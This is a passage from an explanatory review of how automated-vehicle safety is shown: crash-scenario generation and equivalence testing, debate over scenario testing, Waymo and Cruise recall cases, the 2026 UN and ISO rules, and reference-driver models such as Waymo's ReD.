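Ordinary traffic contains almost no crashes, so anyone who wants a representative set of crashes has to combine sources that are each biased in a different way. Wu (2026), in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, does this for rear-end crashes. Wu used three collections:

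- SHRP2 recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,300 cars in the United States. Its few crashes are mostly minor.
- CISS covers US crashes that the police reported and in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Of its 1,125 rear-end crashes, only 113 have data from the recorders in both cars.
- GIDAS-PCM covers injury crashes in parts of Germany. Experts reconstructed the last five seconds from physical evidence, so the movements depend partly on their assumptions.

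A simulation based only on SHRP2 would understate the severity of crashes, and one based only on the other two datasets would overstate it. Wu described every crash with the same 12 parameters and weighted the cases so that the combined data would cover the full range of severity.

No source had all 12 parameters together. Wu sampled six parameters for the lead car from one model and five covering both cars from another, then matched the samples on the two parameters that the models share. This gave nine parameters, and Wu drew the other three from their separate distributions. Wu then simulated each combination and kept 5,000 that ended in a rear-end crash after about five seconds. Keeping only the crashes changed the parameter distributions, so Wu reweighted the remaining runs until each parameter matched its reference distribution again.

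Researchers who compare simulated scenarios with real traffic often treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of a match, a mistake that Groeger and Murphy noted in simulator studies. Wu adds that a test can also detect differences too small to matter.

Wu's remedy is equivalence testing, which accepts the synthetic set only if the whole range of plausible differences from the real crashes lies within a limit fixed beforehand. Suppose the set will be used to estimate the share of crashes an emergency braking system would prevent, and an error of up to five percentage points is tolerable. With 100 real crashes, the plausible difference might run from −8 to +12 points. A conventional test would find no difference, but the set would not pass the equivalence test because the error could be as large as 12 points. With 10,000 real crashes, the range might be +1 to +3 points. A conventional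 test would find a difference, but the set would pass the equivalence test because the whole range is within five points.

The purpose of the study has to determine both the limit and the measures. Sideways movement matters for lane keeping but hardly matters for emergency braking, so including it in a braking study could cause a good set of scenarios to fail.

Wu could not apply this standard to the 5,000 synthetic crashes, because no complete set of real crashes exists to compare them with. Wu instead ran conventional difference tests on the parameters that have reference data, and acknowledges that such tests can't establish representativeness. The crashes also involve only cars moving forwards in one lane. Because the method starts from human drivers' crashes, it can show how many of those a system would prevent, but not what new crashes the system might cause, such as a rear-end collision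 after it brakes unnecessarily.

### The dispute over scenario testing

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario testing lacks the statistical basis that a safety claim needs. They say that its users can't yet answer four questions:

- When has a team tested enough? The possible combinations of parameters are too many to try, and any measure of how many have been covered depends on how finely the team divides them.
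- How much risk remains afterwards? Covering 100% of a list doesn't translate into a crash probability.
- Does it always make cars safer than driving the same number of ordinary miles would?
- How much does an imperfect simulation change the answer?

Their argument about the third question starts from an old study of faults in large IBM software systems. E. Adams found that over 60% were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten in the same period. A team that searches for unusual failures may therefore fix many faults and barely improve the car, whereas ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that matter most in use.

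That is persuasive for minor failures but less so for deadly ones. At 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, a car that drives 50,000 miles a year would be involved in a death about once in 2,000 years. A single fault that killed someone once in every 5,000 years of one car's driving would cause deaths at about 40% of that rate. In a fleet of 3,871 robotaxis, the number in Waymo's June 2026 recall, the same fault would kill someone roughly every 15 months.

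Zhao and colleagues also compare the two approaches mathematically. Suppose a car has one fault, which causes failures in a fraction q of real situations and is perfectly repaired once found. The chance that the fault is still undetected after t random situations is (1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario testing, that chance depends on how many tests fall in the class that contains the fault and how often the fault causes failures there. The table applies their formulas to two invented faults, with 1,000 tests either drawn at random from real driving or divided equally among 50 classes.

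| Fault | Share of driving in its class | Failures within the class | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that scenario tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a rare class | 0.1% | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| In a common class | 20% | 1% | 14% | 82% |

Scenario testing does far better when the fault lies in a rare class and far worse when it lies in a common one. With equal numbers of tests per class, it goes from better to worse when a class's share of driving rises above one divided by the number of classes, here 2%. A team can correct much of this weakness by giving common classes more tests, but only if it knows each class's share of driving.

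For the fourth question, they propose comparing failure rates in simulation and on the road. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which just meets the requirement. The team then runs 50,000 simulations and estimates a rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

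That narrow range is for the simulator's failure rate. The 500 real situations are consistent with a rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and a tolerance of two percentage points is large when the rate is 3%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could match the overall rate while producing quite different failures. They also acknowledge that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, which leaves no real failures to compare with the simulated ones.

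Scenario testing avoids the cost and danger of staging rare events on real roads. It also lets a team rerun a whole set of scenarios after each software update, whereas road mileage is evidence only about the version that drove it. Exposure data, which show how often situations occur in traffic, stay useful for longer than test results because recordings of ordinary human-driven cars do not depend on the automated car's software. These recordings do not perfectly match what an automated car will encounter, since one that leaves large gaps will attract more cut-ins than a human driver does.

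Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They say that scenario testing can support an estimate of risk if the team uses the distribution of situations within and between classes, and that they aim to complement existing methods. The disagreement therefore rests on the earlier distinction between finding faults and showing that a vehicle is ready. Finding faults needs no statistical foundation, but Zhao and colleagues are right that a pass rate on a list of scenarios is close to worthless as evidence of a crash rate without exposures. The exposures of the most dangerous events are also the least certain numbers in the calculation.

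Road mileage isn't enough on its own either, because few fleets will ever drive far enough on one version of the software to measure its death rate. The most defensible approach is to use mileage for frequent, less severe outcomes and weighted scenarios for rare, severe ones, then check that the two agree on outcomes that both cover. If the scenarios predict four minor crashes per million km and the fleet has twelve, something is wrong with the exposure estimates, the simulator or the list of scenarios.

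### A pickup towed at an angle

A weighted sum also leaves out any situation that nobody put on the list. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck into the lane to the right. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo reports that one of its driverless cars came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

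Nobody was hurt, and both collisions happened at low relative speed. Waymo's software may have wrongly predicted where the towed vehicle would go, because the vehicle's rear wheels were turned and it did not follow directly behind the truck. Waymo called such a combination "exceptionally rare", updated the software in its cars between 20 December and 12 January, and recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

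A headset study with scripted automation tests only the driver, so it could not have found this fault. It could have measured whether a driver supervising a level 2 car with the same fault would intervene in time, but only if someone had already thought of the fault.

Running Waymo's real software in a simulator could have found the collision if the simulation had included a vehicle towed at a persistent angle. A scenario called "tow truck ahead" would probably not have been enough, because most people would picture the towed vehicle following in line. The simulator would have needed the angle as a parameter and a model of towing that lets a vehicle swing out. A search algorithm might then have found the collision quickly, but it could have run for years without success if the angle had not been a parameter.

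An immersive set-up might help people think of the angle of the towed pickup. A tow-truck driver controlling the truck in the scene might load the pickup badly or stay in the turn lane because that is what happens at work. No evidence shows that this finds more faults than interviewing the same driver, which would be much cheaper.

The second collision complicates the statistics because the rule of three and the weighted sum both treat events as independent, and the two cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks came in clusters too. The Washington Times (2026) reports that its cars drove into closed construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Treating these as 13 independent events gives an estimated upper limit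 on the true rate of about 1.7 times the observed rate, but treating them as three occasions raises that limit to almost three times the observed rate.

Those failures, which led to the June recall, involved a well-known hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a further recall in November over closed freeway lanes and another over manual traffic control. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the case behind the flooded-road recall, in which an empty Waymo car detected possible deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. A catalogue with entries for "roadworks" and "flooded road" would have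 covered both hazards but could still have missed these failures.

Some failures start after a collision, when most tests have already stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* records that the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over. NHTSA's investigation quotes Cruise as saying that the software could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground, when the car should have stayed still.

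A test that only checks whether a car avoids a collision will miss that fault, because the run ends at the impact. The intersection experiment with injected false perceptions, for example, ended each run as soon as the car collided. Continuing the simulation for another 30 seconds would take almost no extra effort and would show what the car does next, whether the test runs in software alone or with a person in the driver's seat.

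## Stating a safety claim that simulator evidence can support

Once a team has its results and has estimated how well its scenarios match real traffic, it has to state what the results show. Manufacturers do this in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new UN rules, divides into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "supervising drivers can prevent this crash". Evidence is a test result or a record from the road, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Simulator studies tend to go wrong in the argument, by generalizing a sound result from 24 people in a headset to everyone who buys the car.

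### Building one claim step by step

Suppose a carmaker sells a level 2 car that occasionally fails to detect a motorcycle, and wants to claim that at least 90% of drivers will prevent the collision. Its researchers test 60 drivers in virtual reality, exposing each to one unexpected failure, and 57 avoid the collision. The argument from this result to the claim has five steps.

1. From the sample to similar drivers. The observed share is 95%, but with 60 drivers the true share could be as low as about 88%. The result therefore doesn't support a claim of 90%, even inside the simulator. With three collisions, the team would have needed 76 drivers. With none, 29 would have been enough.

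2. From the simulator to the road. The claim states a value, so it needs absolute validity. Drivers seem to respond faster in real cars, which would make the simulator result too pessimistic. Volunteers in an experiment are probably more alert than owners on their way to work, which would make it too optimistic. The team can't assume that these errors cancel out. Better graphics may not help either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that narrowing a measured gap between simulation and reality is useful to an assessor only if someone has established how that gap relates to the claim.

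3. From these drivers to the customers. If nobody in the sample was over 42, the result is weak evidence about a 70-year-old owner.

4. From one event to others of its kind. Wang and colleagues found that drivers left themselves less time at night and when the hazard started out hidden, so a daytime result with the motorcycle in plain view probably flatters the drivers.

5. From the prototype to the car on sale. A software update that changes how hard a driver must push before the automation lets go of the wheel also changes the driver's task.

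If the team can't get evidence for one of these steps, it should narrow the claim. The results from the 60 drivers support the statement "In this simulator, at least 85% of drivers like ours would avoid one daytime failure involving a motorcycle." This claim is much less impressive, but a reviewer can check it and a later track test can extend it.

### Three wordings and what each one needs

| Claim | What immersive evidence adds | What else it needs |
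|---|---|---|
| "Drivers notice this warning sooner than that one." | Most of the evidence | Relative validity for noticing warnings, and a sample that resembles the buyers |
| "Drivers can take over safely when this car asks them to." | The share of drivers who cope, and the mistakes that the others make | A comparison with real driving, and proof that the software asks in time |
| "This vehicle is safer than a human driver." | Human responses for a reference driver, and failure rates for any hand-over | Tests of the real software, exposure data, credible simulation and a road record |

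The claim about warnings is the easiest to support because any error that affects both warnings equally cancels out, but it is also easy to overstate. If one warning gets drivers to look up 0.3 seconds sooner, a car at 108 km/h has travelled nine metres less by then. How many crashes this prevents depends on how many drivers would otherwise have looked up less than 0.3 seconds too late, which the experiment may not have measured. The claim should therefore cover only how quickly drivers notice.

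The claim about takeovers covers both the driver and the software. An experiment with a scripted takeover request assumes that the car has detected the problem. If 98% of drivers cope when they get a request in time, but the software issues one in time in only 90% of the cases that need it, about 88% of the necessary takeovers succeed. Improving the warning sound can't raise that figure above 90%. Testers can measure how often the software issues the request in time without a driver, by running the real system through the same situations.

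"Safer than a human driver" doesn't define the vehicle, "safer" or the human driver. The vehicle has to mean one software version in one operational design domain. "Safer" could refer to deaths, injuries or all collisions, and a car might do better on one and worse on another. The human could be the average driver or a sober, attentive one. If drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers cover 5% of the miles and cause 35% of the crashes, the remaining drivers crash at about 68% of the average rate. A car that crashes 30% less often per mile than average would then still be slightly worse than a sober, attentive driver.

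A level 4 car has no driver to test, so immersive experiments contribute less. They can show how pedestrians and other drivers react to the car, how well remote staff understand a scene, and how humans would have handled the same event.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving systems, because its members belong to two treaties. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including Japan, South Korea and the countries of the European Union, approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. Countries that apply the regulation must accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes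 the United States, China and Canada. It is a shared technical standard that each country can choose to write into its own law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries as a draft on 30 July. It will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month away, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, which is right if too few countries object to block it.

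The global technical regulation has a different status because the vote to adopt it doesn't bind any manufacturer. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted it into the treaty's registry on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for incorporating some or all of the text, and must notify WP.29 if it decides it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, although the text may influence American regulators.

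Under both sets of rules, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, write a safety case, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor their cars after sale. The performance requirements are qualitative. For example, Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". In GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade an assessor, and can't pass by completing a fixed list of scenarios.

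The rules for simulation work the same way. According to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by an engineer at the simulator company rFpro, the draft required manufacturers to document what their simulation tools apply to, along with the tools' limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Manufacturers also had to estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft required quality in proportion to the risk but set no minimum level of realism. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, added a paragraph on documenting the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, and WP.29 included the amendment in the text it adopted.

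For a headset study, such a document might state the display's resolution and delay, the speeds and distances over which the team compared simulator driving with real driving, and how many people felt too sick to finish. It should also list the claims the simulator can't support. For example, if the headset can't show a motorcycle at 100 metres, the safety case shouldn't include results about noticing distant motorcycles.

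Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the parts of Regulation 185 on choosing scenarios. Manufacturers must explain how they identified their scenarios, including critical situations and failures, and must set measures and targets for how well the scenarios cover the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road results together give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, because the paragraphs it quotes include real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence.

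Even excellent coverage does not give a crash rate unless the manufacturer also weights the results by exposure. People can also disagree about what is "foreseeable". In May 2026, experts working on the rules discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

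The draft rules hold an automated system to the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argues that this hypothetical driver is not enough of a benchmark without objective criteria for measuring against it. It also wants independent assessment, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and a safety case that nobody else reviews could become a paperwork exercise. Both objections seem right, and they apply especially to simulations, where the manufacturer chooses the scenarios, the simulator and often the model of the human driver.

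One remedy is to let an assessor choose some of the tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed in April 2026 that assessors could request results for situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence. They could also vary the conditions of scenarios the manufacturer had already run, up to and beyond the edge of the operational design domain. A system tuned to its own test list would probably do noticeably worse on these variations, so even a few dozen would be informative.

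Assessors may have to start without settled guidance on how to judge whether a simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that WP.29 could adopt the accompanying draft guidance in March 2027, about two months after Regulation 185 could take effect.

### European rules and the rules for driver assistance

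The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to automated valet parking. It defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. This partly settles what "safer than a human" means, because a robotaxi that works in city centres must be compared with people driving in those city centres.

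The Commission's definition of critical scenarios includes exceptionally unlikely conditions, heavy rain, low sun that dazzles cameras, and human factors. However, experiments on emergency takeovers are almost irrelevant under these rules, because a vehicle that people can also drive manually may switch between manual and automated driving only while stationary, and an operator on board is not allowed to drive it.

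The regulation also sets criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains, the linked programs that make up a simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls these criteria a useful baseline but finds them general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. It compares five ways of assessing credibility, including a NASA standard, and finds that all five judge individual models rather than the whole simulation. That can miss problems in a driving simulator, where the head tracker, traffic model, graphics and display might each add an acceptable 20 milliseconds of delay but together add 80, enough to distort a comparison with reaction times on the road.

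UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, is the relevant regulation for level 2 cars. It defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition has arisen, which is what the carmaker in the motorcycle example was trying to measure. The introduction lists audits of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use as ways to assess a system. Simulation isn't listed, but an annex gives principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. A manufacturer that used a headset study to support its controllability figures would still need the physical tests.

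UNECE also acknowledges that better systems encourage drivers to supervise less, and that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. An immersive study can address this gap by staging a single silent failure after a long, uneventful drive. A controllability figure from drivers who expect a failure leaves out the disengaged drivers UNECE is most concerned about.

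### Qualifying the simulator itself

In October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for deciding whether a virtual test environment is good enough for evaluating automated driving systems. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes its three levels:

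- Performance of the environment, which concerns how it behaves when it runs.
- The process by which its makers developed it.
- Its use, since a good simulator can still give a misleading answer in a test it doesn't suit.

WMG, the University of Warwick's manufacturing group, and Transport Canada jointly led the work. WMG's earlier *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) is organised around the same three ideas. Highways News reports that the scheme can support evidence for approval under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

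The published scope of ISO (2026) covers open-loop environments, which feed the driving system a fixed recording, and closed-loop environments, where the system's actions change what happens next. The scheme doesn't assess individual models, such as a camera model, or the driving system itself, so a simulator's qualification is not evidence that any car is safe.

It is unclear whether the ISO/PAS 34506 scheme covers a simulator with a person inside. Someone steering in a headset does form a closed loop, and the scope doesn't exclude people, but it doesn't mention them either. The scope of ISO's March 2026 draft listed simulations that contain a model, the real software, the real hardware or a whole vehicle, but not driver-in-the-loop simulation. A related standard for scenario testing, ISO 34502, leaves out misuse and the human-machine interface, according to BSI's *Scenario based safety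 evaluation framework*. A team should therefore not treat qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 as proof that drivers behave realistically in its simulator.

It can still borrow the three levels. Under performance, it would measure the delay and resolution and compare drivers' responses with those on a track. Under process, it would record how it built and checked each event, and which software version it used. Under usage, it would state who may take part, how much the experimenter tells them, and which conclusions the comparison with real driving supports. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* describes the same limit for simulators in general, as qualification supports a bounded assessment and not unrestricted performance. UN testing guidelines ask for a justification whenever someone extends a result beyond the scenarios used for validation, as studies of rare events nearly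 always must.

### Reference drivers and where their numbers come from

To decide whether an automated car should have avoided a crash, an assessor needs to know what a good human driver would have done. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, the model does the following:

1. It perceives a risk once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
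2. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It builds up to full braking, 7.59 m/s², over 0.6 seconds.

In the cut-in example from earlier, the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, so the model starts braking about 1.5 seconds after the lane change begins. It avoids the collision with about five metres to spare when the gap is 0.8 seconds, but crashes when the gap is 0.4 seconds. An automated car that hit the other vehicle would therefore fail the comparison only at the 0.8-second gap.

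The result is sensitive to the model's response time. If the model took half a second longer to respond, it would crash at the 0.8-second gap too, and the same collision by an automated car would no longer count against the manufacturer. In the motorway study by Eriksson and colleagues, drivers took about 1.5 seconds longer to resume control in the simulator than on the road. If even a third of that difference were included in the reference driver's response time, the test would be too easy for the automated car to pass.

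Regulation 157's own values may have this problem. Its original text attributes the 0.375 metres and the 0.4 seconds to Japanese research, the 0.75 seconds to common data in Japan, and the braking to experiments by Japan and NHTSA, but it doesn't state whether any of those experiments used a simulator. Anyone who relies on the model should trace the values to the original experiments.

A fixed reaction time is also a crude model of a driver, because people respond quickly to an obvious danger and slowly to an ambiguous one. Waymo's NIEON model (short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict") treats a response as the result of surprise. The driver expects the traffic to continue in a certain way and acts once enough evidence has built up against that expectation. Waymo's researchers fitted a simple version of this idea to real crashes and near-crashes in the SHRP2 recordings. These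 are better data for the purpose than simulator drives because the drivers really were surprised, although few of the crashes were severe.

NIEON mainly models when a person would respond. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. ReD models the whole process of responding. It continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do, allows for uncertainty about their intentions, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also act early to avoid a conflict. ReD doesn't need people to annotate each case, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios.

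Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures. In the researchers' 2025 preprint, the model reproduced drivers' behaviour in two situations, a lead car braking and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. It matched combined results from earlier studies and detailed results from a driving-simulator experiment, including when drivers responded and which manoeuvre they chose. The evidence for ReD therefore comes partly from simulated driving, so the doubts about timing in simulators apply to it too. Assuming that ReD is as accurate in other situations, such as a pickup towed at an angle, is an extrapolation.

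Waymo uses ReD to assess its own driving software, so it has an interest in how well this reference driver performs. A slightly slow ReD would make Waymo's software look better, and few outsiders could tell. Waymo has reduced this problem by publishing the method and releasing research code, but the licence is non-commercial, so a rival can't use the code freely for product development. Avoiding the conflict of interest would require an independent group to test the model on events that weren't used to develop it.

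Researchers could use an immersive simulator for such a test by putting 60 drivers through an event, running the model through the same event, and comparing the responses. The comparison should cover the spread of responses as well as the average. If 60% of the drivers avoid the crash, a model that always avoids it represents a better-than-typical driver, and one that always crashes is too weak to represent a careful driver. Researchers could then use the same drivers and events to test reference models from several companies.

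### What the road record adds

Unlike a reference driver, which shows what a person might have done in chosen events, a road record covers everything that happened. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers. No simulator study could have produced this figure, because it includes every situation the cars met, at its natural frequency, even those nobody had thought to list. For ordinary crashes on the roads where Waymo operates, it is much stronger evidence than any collection of simulated scenarios.

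Such a comparison depends on both groups driving on similar roads, at similar hours and in similar weather, and on counting crashes the same way for both, since human drivers don't report every minor collision. It also applies only to the system studied, so Waymo's result is not evidence about a level 2 car, whose safety depends on a supervising human.

The figure is even less informative about rare, severe events. Suppose human drivers have 200 police-reportable crashes and one death per 100 million miles, and an automated fleet cuts both by 68%, to 64 crashes and 0.32 deaths. If the fleet's software also has a rare fault that causes one additional fatal crash per 100 million miles, the crash rate rises to 65, still 67.5% below the human rate. But the death rate rises to 1.32, above the human rate. Over 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo has driven, there is about a 14% chance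 that this fault would cause no deaths.

As with the towed pickup, simulation can find such a fault only if the tests include the situation that triggers it. But once the fault is known, a simulator can show whether a repair works, while another case might not occur on the road for years.

Better reporting would make the two kinds of evidence easier to combine. Consumer Reports wants regulators to collect data on miles driven with the automation switched on, because crash counts mean little without it. It also wants to know whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a system failed, and whether remote staff were involved. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN rules require manufacturers to report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. These reports could show how often real cars encounter the situations in a scenario catalogue.

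The June amendment to the UN text also requires cars to record images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. Researchers could turn those recordings into concrete scenarios for a headset, with the real gaps and speeds. Seven seconds is too short to capture the start of some events, though, such as the 19 Autopilot crashes in which NHTSA found the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more.
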